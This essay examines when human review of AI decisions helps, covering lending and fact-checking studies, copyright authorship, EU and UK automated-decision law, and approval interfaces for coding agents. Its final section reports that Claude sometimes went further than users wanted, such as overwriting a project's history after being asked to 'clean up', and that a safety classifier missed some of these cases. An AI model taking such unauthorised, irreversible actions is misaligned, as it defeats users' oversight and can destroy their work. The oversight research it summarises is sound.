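Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Governments adopt questionable algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. But people are generally bad at this oversight, so the rules give false reassurance and make the algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the reviewer.

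Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes the team behind the grading experiment, who similarly complain that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

Some reviewers do correct flawed systems. Lee and colleagues describe a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where the algorithm alone would have selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. The staff's decisions reduced that gap to 9 points. In another child-welfare study, staff were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

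Another reply is that removing the reviewer wouldn't fix the algorithm. A bank that refuses loans automatically would still ignore the roadworks, and the baker would have nobody to tell about them.

Green mainly objects to rules that assume oversight works, whereas these replies count against the claim that it never works. Lee and colleagues cite Green and warn against treating their admissions result as a general endorsement of human review. Wharton makes the related point that companies can create an illusion of control if they require a human in the loop without changing how they pay people and hold them accountable. For example, if a human must sign each refusal, an officer whose bonus depends on files closed per hour has a reason to sign without reviewing the file carefully.

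## When does a human decision-maker improve on full automation?

A reviewer who corrects some of the software's decisions can still leave a bank worse off, because some corrections are mistakes and every review takes time. To justify keeping a person on a case, the bank has to compare the result with what the software would have done alone. The person may have information the model lacks, such as the roadworks that cut the baker's takings. But people also have biases, cost money and may try less once software does most of the work.

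Let h be the probability that the person gets a case right, with whatever help the software gives, and a the probability that the software gets it right alone. If a wrong decision costs L and the person's time costs c, the person is worth having when

(h − a) × L > c.

If a wrong loan decision costs the bank €1,000 and the half hour an officer spends on each decision costs €30, the officer's accuracy has to be more than 3 percentage points higher than the software's to justify the expense.

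### Choosing which cases to automate

The gap between h and a varies from case to case, so a bank doesn't have to treat every application the same way. Suppose it gets 1,000 applications, and the software is confident about 600 of them.

| Cases | Right if software decides | Right if officers decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 confident | 582 (97%) | 570 (95%) |
| 400 uncertain | 260 (65%) | 300 (75%) |
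| All 1,000 | 842 | 870 |

If the software decides the confident cases and officers decide only the uncertain ones, the bank gets 582 + 300 = 882 decisions right. Having officers review the other 600 cases too would take up their time and result in 12 fewer correct decisions. Full review still beats full automation by 28 correct decisions, so a bank that tested only those two options would have officers review every file.

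Under this arrangement, nobody looks at the 18 confident cases that the software gets wrong. Officers would have got 30 of the confident cases wrong, but the software's mistakes may fall mostly on one group, such as self-employed applicants. The bank can find this out only if it keeps sending officers a random sample of confident cases.

### When better software makes people try less

The example assumes that officers work equally hard however the bank divides the cases. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans dropped this assumption in a 2020 model (described in Miller 2020). In their model, an organisation chooses how good its AI is and who has the final say, and people gather information more carefully when the decision is theirs. So even if the AI would decide better, Athey says, an organisation might "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention."

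The model distinguishes four kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | Who has the final say | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | AI | It almost never errs, and the organisation can afford the training data this takes |
| Unreliable | AI | It errs often enough that people keep checking and compensating for it |
| Augmentation | Person | It helps people without making them stop trying |
| Antagonistic | Person | Its recommendations go against people's preferences, so they work harder to justify a different choice |

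Miller gives the example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. If the organisation gives them an unbiased AI but lets them make the final decision, they may read every application to find arguments for their favourites. If the AI can overrule them, their bias no longer affects who is hired, but they have less reason to read the applications.

A more accurate model can make the combined result worse if the person relies on it more. Suppose an officer gets 95% of the files they study right and accepts the software's answer on the others. If the software is right 85% of the time and the officer studies 80% of the files, together they get 93% right (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85). If an upgrade makes the software right 90% of the time and the officer responds by studying only 30% of the files, together they get 91.5% right (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90).

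### Measuring instead of guessing

A bank can't easily predict how a new system will affect its officers' effort and confidence. For yes-or-no decisions, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method that doesn't require this prediction.

The method starts with an AI system that gives each statement a probability x of being true. These probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements rated 0.7, for example, are true. An AI that decides alone answers "true" above 0.5 and "false" below it, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). It is right 90% of the time when x is 0.9 or 0.1, and 50% of the time when x is 0.5.

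The organisation then shows people the AI's assessments for cases with known answers and records how often the people are right at each value of x, a function that Agarwal and colleagues call V(x). It is a "sufficient statistic", meaning the organisation needs to know nothing else about the people to choose the best arrangement. Their knowledge, biases and effort all affect V(x), but the organisation doesn't have to separate those effects.

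The rule is then to let a person decide wherever V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x), and to automate everything else.

The shape of V also determines how much of the AI's assessment to show the person. If the curve is convex, like a bowl, people do best when they see the exact assessment. If it bulges upwards somewhere, perhaps because clear assessments make people stop trying, the organisation should make some assessments less precise.

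All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI shows them, not on how the AI words it or which cases receive it. This isn't quite true, because cases that are easy for AI tend to be slightly easier for people too.

Someone who used the AI's assessment perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy it. So if accuracy is all that matters, automation helps only because people use advice badly.

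Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking in 2024. They first had 1,501 Americans judge 30 statements each. Participants saw GPT-4o's assessment and a link to a Google search, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They beat GPT-4o when its assessment was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, for example, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy GPT-4o.

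A second group of 2,000 people then tried several arrangements. The table adds GPT-4o alone for comparison.

| Who decides | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases; people on the rest, without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases; people on the rest, with its assessment | 74.9% |

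The best arrangement beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points. It took an average of 20 seconds of human time per statement, compared with 45 when people judged every statement with AI help. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's assessment of the cases assigned to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

People under-responded to the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. For the radiologists in an earlier experiment, neglecting the AI was the larger problem, perhaps because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

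Participants also tried less when the AI's rating was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated 1 than on one rated 0.5. But this barely reduced the quality of their own judgements overall, so the effect in Athey's model was weak. It can be stronger. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40%, and people did better overall with a less precise AI.

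These were amateurs checking facts from Wikipedia, where a search can often give the answer. A loan officer who can phone the baker has a better source of extra information, so the range worth leaving to people could be wider at a bank.

### Hundreds of experiments on people with AI

People working with AI usually do better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two does best alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

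Combining people and AI led to a loss of 0.27 against the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between set options, and a gain of 0.19 when it was to create something. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, though, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

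It mattered more who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When AI was better alone, adding people produced a loss of 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

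Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell a good AI recommendation from a bad one either.

Most of the systems in those studies were older than generative AI, but the pattern has held. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two did better alone. AI alone clearly did better than people at decisions, while the two were about level at creative tasks.

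Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include a test of AI alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first. The benchmark is also demanding, because it assumes an organisation knows in advance whether its people or its AI will do better. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This resembles full review in the loan example, which can do worse than automation even when selective review would do better. Combinations in the newer analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though this is only a correlation.

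### What a loan officer can find out

In these experiments, people usually had little information that the AI lacked. Lending to small firms is different. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender whose AI decided every application from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought loan officers back because a cap on interest rates had led the AI to reject too many applicants. An officer now reads the AI's report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

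For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officers' terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officers did better on 52% of loans, but because of some large losses, their terms earned less than the AI's on average, by about 0.5% of the loan amount.

Loans varied widely around the average. The officers' notes contained what economists call soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, such as a son's promise to help with the interest. This information was associated with better decisions, while personal ties, targets and fatigue were associated with worse ones.

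| Feature of the loan | Difference in officers' effect on profit, as a share of the loan |
| --- | --- |
| Notes mention family support | +0.9 points |
| Notes explain a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.1 |
| Officer lags behind colleagues in approvals | −0.7 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | −1.4 |
| Approved in the half hour before dinner | −0.4 |

The officers may have earned the lender more in total than full automation would have, even though the average effect was −0.5%. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, but Chen and colleagues estimate its profit on them as if it had approved them on its own terms. A fully automated lender would have earned nothing from the borrowers it refused, though it could have lent the money to others. The data also leave out every application that the officers turned down.

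Incentives changed how well the officers used their discretion. In July 2024, the lender began evaluating them on defaults as well as the number of approvals. After that, most kinds of soft information were associated with larger gains, and shared origins were no longer clearly harmful. But fatigue and complicated applications did more harm, probably because careful decisions take more effort.

Officers also have to choose the right cases to override. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan officers improved on an accurate algorithm by correcting a small number of its mistakes. Overrides helped mainly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another, and officers who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. Showing officers the reasons hardly changed how often they overrode it, but made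 their overrides more accurate. They rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones.

People who screened healthcare ideas with GPT-4 followed its advice more when it gave written reasons, but their decisions were no better. Lu's officers instead saw which factors had driven the prediction, and these may be easier to check against a file than a persuasive paragraph.

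### Advice that customers follow

A person can also be useful without improving a decision, if their involvement makes others more willing to act on it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this at a large German savings bank. They trained a model to predict whether personal loans would default, then had 27 bankers use its risk assessments to recommend which loans customers should invest in. The bankers had the final say and departed from the AI's recommendation about 30% of the time.

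The bankers' recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. That difference could easily be chance, but a test of 27 bankers judging ten loans each is too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

The researchers then gave 130 of the bank's customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans. Customers made each decision once alone and again after advice, and had a chance of being paid the result of one decision. Those told that the advice came from a banker working with AI followed it 15.5 percentage points more often than those told that it came from AI alone. They also earned more, mainly on the riskier loans.

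Customers followed the same advice about as often whether its label mentioned a banker and an AI or only a banker, so they didn't seem to think the two worked better together. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues traced the effect mostly to emotional trust rather than a belief that the advice was more accurate.

This kind of trust helps customers only if the advice is good, and Yang and colleagues warn that a banker's involvement could lead customers to follow bad advice from an unreliable AI. The advice in the study was more consistent than a single banker's would have been, since the researchers gave customers the bankers' most common answer for each loan. Because customers responded to the mention of a banker, a bank could get much of the benefit from one who approves everything without reading it.

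### What is left as models improve

If accuracy is the only goal, the best share of the work to leave to people seems to be heading towards zero for tasks like fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its assessments as they had to GPT-4o's.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
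| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with AI help | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still review about one case in seven, but they would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3. Each extra correct answer would take roughly 35 human reviews, compared with 20 before. If people's time costs anything, the best share of cases to give them could reach zero well before AI is perfect. Having people review every case, which used to be slightly better than AI alone, would now be clearly worse.

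Even these figures may overstate how well people perform relative to AI. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

Soft information should keep the human share higher in lending, at least for a while. The Chinese lender's AI used over 20,000 variables, yet officers could still learn something useful in half an hour. But that advantage comes from talking to the borrower, which a chatbot could also do. It could ask the baker why takings fell, and might do so equally well at any time of day. People would then keep an advantage only where borrowers tell them more than they would tell a chatbot, or where somebody has to visit the bakery.

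Customers' trust in human advisers could also keep those advisers involved after they stop improving the advice. But this trust does little to ensure that they have effective control, and it may fade as customers get used to AI.

Accountability is a better reason to keep a human decision-maker, but it doesn't require one for every case. For example, a bank can hold a manager accountable for which loans the software handles and how well it performs.

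The most lasting reason to keep a human decision-maker is that decisions depend on values as well as predictions. Suppose a bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €9,000 on one that defaults. It makes money on average by lending whenever the chance of default is below 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000), or 10%. But refusing a borrower who would have repaid also hurts the borrower. If the bank counts that harm as another €1,000, the cut-off rises to 2,000 / (2,000 + 9,000), or about 18%. A baker with a 12% chance of default gets the loan under the second rule but not the first, and predicting defaults more accurately doesn't settle how much weight the bank should give to the harm to borrowers.

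## How much human control does the law require?

A bank that finds software better than its officers at deciding small loans may still have to keep people involved, because European law restricts decisions that no person takes part in. The magazine with the article on swimming pools can print a picture that AI generated without any human help, but if nobody owns the copyright, a rival can print the same picture.

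### What a prompt leaves out

American copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, lines or notes of a work, but not the ideas behind it. Any artist may draw a caretaker locking the gates of a seaside pool, but may not copy another artist's drawing of that scene.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this rule to generated work. The Office concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control to make them authors. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, and the generator determines how to express them. The Office's example is a generated picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a Sunday newspaper. The prompt included all of those details, but it didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the human hand holding the newspaper.

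In the Copyright Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times doesn't strengthen the user's claim to copyright. The Office compares it to rolling dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the generator turns words into a picture. The effort involved doesn't count either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright depends on originality, not hard work.

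Some defenders of prompting point to Jackson Pollock, who dripped paint onto canvas and couldn't have known where every drop would land. The Office replies that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and where to add paint, and carried out those choices with his own body. In its view, the degree of control matters, not whether the result is predictable. This seems right, because someone who reruns a stranger's prompt with the same seed can predict the picture without having decided anything about it.

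People who use AI can still own part of a work, or all of it, if they contribute in other ways:

| What the person does | What copyright covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts their own work into the generator | The parts of it that people can still perceive in the output | *Rose Enigma*, a picture based on a drawing by the artist Kris Kashtanova |
| Selects and arranges generated material | The selection and arrangement, but not each item | *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic by Kashtanova |
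| Modifies generated material | The changes, if they are creative enough | An illustrator repaints the caretaker's face by hand |
| Uses AI only to assist | The whole work, as usual | A song in which AI gave another singer's recording the voice of Randy Travis, who had lost much of his speech to a stroke |

Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney. The Copyright Office accepted copyright in the text and the arrangement, but not in the images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Another artist could therefore reuse one of the pictures, but not Kashtanova's sequence of words and pictures.

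Regenerating an image one region at a time can also count as authorship. In January 2025, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker generated an image and then regenerated about 35 parts of it. The registration covers only how the maker selected and arranged the generated parts, because software drew the whole picture.

The American rule doesn't suit the way people now divide work with AI. People tend to keep the planning decisions, which mostly produce ideas, and leave the execution decisions, which mostly produce expression, to AI. Copyright protects only expression. Much of the code from a typical Claude Code session might therefore belong to nobody, although a programmer who rewrites or arranges parts of it could own those contributions.

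### An undecided case about 624 prompts

Two lawsuits against Shira Perlmutter, as head of the US Copyright Office, have challenged the office's approach. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his own AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on March 2, 2026, according to Mills. This leaves the ruling in place but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with it.

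In the Thaler case, the appeals court ruled out copyright for a work with no human author, but didn't decide how much a person has to contribute to a work made with AI's help. It didn't reach that question because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture by itself, and the court refused to consider his later argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine.

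*Allen v. Perlmutter* could settle more. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He also edited the picture with Photoshop. The Copyright Office asked him to give up any claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated. When he declined, the Office refused to register the picture, and he sued.

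In August 2025, Allen compared his use of AI to using a camera. The Office argued in January 2026 that he was trying to claim expression Midjourney had created, according to the case summaries in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The court has apparently not ruled yet, since neither Law360 nor the Artificial Inventor Project's page, *Allen v Perlmutter*, lists a ruling.

Allen has a point that the Office's rule treats 624 prompts much like one, even if he used each prompt to keep what he liked and change one thing. But in 2022 Midjourney had no tool for changing only one region of a picture, so most of his prompts probably produced a new picture or a loose variation on an old one. A court could rule against Allen on those facts and still accept a claim from someone with newer tools. The Office's position also allows for this, because it decides case by case and limits its conclusion about prompts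 to current technology.

### Chinese, Italian and Indian rulings

The Beijing Internet Court took the opposite view of prompting in November 2023. A user named Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger named Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court treated the software as a tool and Li as the author, because Li had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the parameters, and adjusted both after seeing the first results. It awarded Li 500 yuan, or about $70. In 2025, a court in Changshu, near Shanghai, also recognised copyright in a picture that its maker had generated with Midjourney and then edited.

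The US Copyright Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, while the Beijing court treated Li's revisions as evidence of personal taste and judgement. The Chinese approach gives more credit to people who know what they want, but also to people whose revisions had little effect on the picture.

Even where prompting can count, people have to prove what they did. In a later case, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim by someone who had kept no records of how they made an image and offered only a reconstruction. The Court of Genoa recently dismissed a claim to the viral "Brainrot" characters. *Can AI-generated 'Brainrot' characters qualify as copyright-protected works?* (Arushi, 2026) reports that the applicants hadn't proved authorship or shown that the characters reflected the authors' own creative contribution. This fits Amin and colleagues' finding that a transcript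 and a finished text can't establish who contributed what. Anyone who hopes to own generated work should probably keep their prompts, drafts and edits.

India's Copyright Office considered the same picture as the American courts in Thaler's case. In August 2026, it refused to register Thaler's AI system, DABUS, as the author, but held that the picture could be original and that Thaler was its author in law. The Indian statute defines the author of a computer-generated work as the person who "causes the work to be created", and Thaler had designed the system, chosen its training method and supplied its inputs. The registrar wrote, "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work" (quoted by Thyagarajan in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*).

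Thaler's application failed because he wouldn't unconditionally change the author's name on it. He has appealed, and the Delhi High Court will hear the matter further in March 2027, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*.

The Indian decision suggests that a person can own a work in India without making any choices about that particular work. It doesn't settle whether prompts are enough, because Thaler says DABUS made the picture without one. The decision's reasoning is hard to apply to ordinary users, who neither design nor train the generators they use. With Midjourney, for example, the company built the system, but the person who typed the prompt also caused the picture to exist.

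### When a credit score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it applies even if nobody invokes it. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

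The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule easily by having software do all the work and somebody else make the official decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made this harder. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

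According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA wouldn't have counted as the decision-maker and the lender generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA arrived at the score. SCHUFA had no formal control over the loan, so the judgment in effect based legal duties on actual control.

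The CJEU didn't say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. The German court's evidence was how often lenders refused applicants with low scores. This can mislead, because American judges often agreed with software that had little influence on them. A bank might likewise refuse most people with low scores because its own files show the same unpaid debts. To find out how much the score influences the bank, someone would have to vary it at random, as researchers did with university applicants, and courts can hardly expect that in every case.

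The judgment is also less clear about a bank that calculates its own scores, since the CJEU based much of its reasoning on the split between agency and lender. European regulators' guidelines cover that situation better. They require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and token involvement is not enough.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version that would let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says the Council, which represents the member states, removed the change from an early draft of its position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital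 Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its final negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act approaches human control through the design of the system. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They can build in the means of oversight, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

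| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | At the lending desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | The officer knows that the model does badly with self-employed applicants |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The officer knows that it's tempting to accept the next recommendation after 200 good ones |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows whether a 12% risk of default covers one year or five |
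| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can approve the baker's loan when the software recommends refusal |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | The officer can halt the refusal letters after a faulty update |

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could do great harm in those settings.

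Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It may be enough for someone who understands the system to monitor it and be able to stop it. A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 while sending loan refusals automatically, and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on developers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Awareness may not help much. Warning people that an autocomplete was biased did not change how much it influenced them. A warning also doesn't give a loan officer enough time to study 200 files.

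One reply is that awareness is only one of the five clauses, and the article as a whole requires effective oversight. A regulator could object to software that displays a warning about automation bias but makes overriding a recommendation nearly impossible. Another article of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

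None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and similar uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. By then, only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published.

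Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. But Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't look excessive for a lender, because a bank whose officers can't interpret a credit score or reverse a refusal could already be violating the GDPR.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to automate most significant decisions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

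These rules apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The British data protection regulator says in its AI guidance that reviewers must actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should consider all the input data and other relevant factors. A loan officer who sees only a score and a few stock reasons would probably not meet this standard, even with an unlimited right to override.

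Critics of the British change can fairly say that it puts the burden on the person affected. The baker has to understand that software refused the loan, and then ask for a review. In the change's favour, people who ask for a review often bring information that the software lacked, so an officer may achieve more by reviewing those cases than by signing every file. But the people who ask aren't necessarily the ones the software treated wrongly.

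California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

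The California law deliberately requires a doctor only for denials, so software may still approve care by itself. This makes sense because a wrong denial saves the insurer money, which gives it little reason to look for such mistakes. The law's weakness is that it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to test whether their doctors catch errors, so a doctor could sign denials without reading the files, as doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly did. But because the law lists what the doctor must consider, computer logs showing that nobody opened the patient's history would be evidence of a violation.

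### Control over the work and control over the outcome

| Rule | What a person must do or be able to do | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US copyright | Contribute expression that people can perceive in the work, including by arranging or modifying it | In force; the Allen case is apparently undecided |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | In force; the EU is negotiating changes |
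| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, override and stop the system | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| UK data protection law | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or intervene on request | In force since February 2026 |
| California health insurance law | Review the patient's case before any denial on medical grounds | In force since January 2025 |

Copyright law and rules on automated decisions differ in the human control they require because they protect different people. Copyright lets an author stop everyone else from copying a work, so the author must have contributed something to it. Rules on automated decisions mainly protect the person affected by the decision, who needs someone able to notice and correct mistakes.

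An unused right to make changes can therefore satisfy the law on automated decisions but not copyright law. If a loan officer studies the baker's file, agrees with the software and signs the refusal, that is probably enough human control over the decision, because the officer could have changed the result and considered doing so. But if the magazine writer reads a chatbot's article just as carefully and publishes it unchanged, the writer owns none of the chatbot's wording in the United States. Conversely, an officer who rewrites every refusal letter from scratch but has no power to approve loans might well own the copyright in the letters, despite having no part in the decisions.

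## Which interface designs leave people with real choices?

The EU's AI Act doesn't tell developers which buttons, warnings or displays will make human oversight effective. These details can change a loan officer's decisions even when the officer's right to overrule the software stays the same. To give people effective control, a design has to present a choice while they can still change the outcome, and leave them enough time and information to choose well.

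### Approving each action

The simplest design makes an agent ask for permission before every action. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they have too many requests to approve.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. But Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, though they weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose than real users. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could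 explain the decline, but testers who clicked without reading may also have reached 50 requests sooner.

Suppose a developer can spend 10 minutes a day on an agent's requests, and the agent sends 200. That leaves 3 seconds for each. If the software automatically approves the 190 routine requests, the developer has 60 seconds for each of the 10 that matter, which is long enough to read a command and check what it would delete.

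Picking the right ten is difficult. In Claude Code, an automated check has replaced most approvals. It ignores edits to project files because users can review and reverse them later. A classifier judges riskier actions, such as most system commands. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised this by only about half a percentage point.

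The classifier did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than Anthropic's employees wanted, and let 17% of them through. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The check also doesn't give users the full minute for each difficult case. Users usually have to step in only after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The check makes the agent safer but gives users few additional decisions.

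### Reviewing a plan

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. A plan presents the main choices together, before the agent has done any work that the user would have to throw away.

But people skim plans too. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or approving them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes."

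Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that separately lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria (checks the finished work must pass) so that users can comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one task with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
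| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time from first plan to approval | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Users' requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Users' requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Users' demands in the approved plan that the agent met | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

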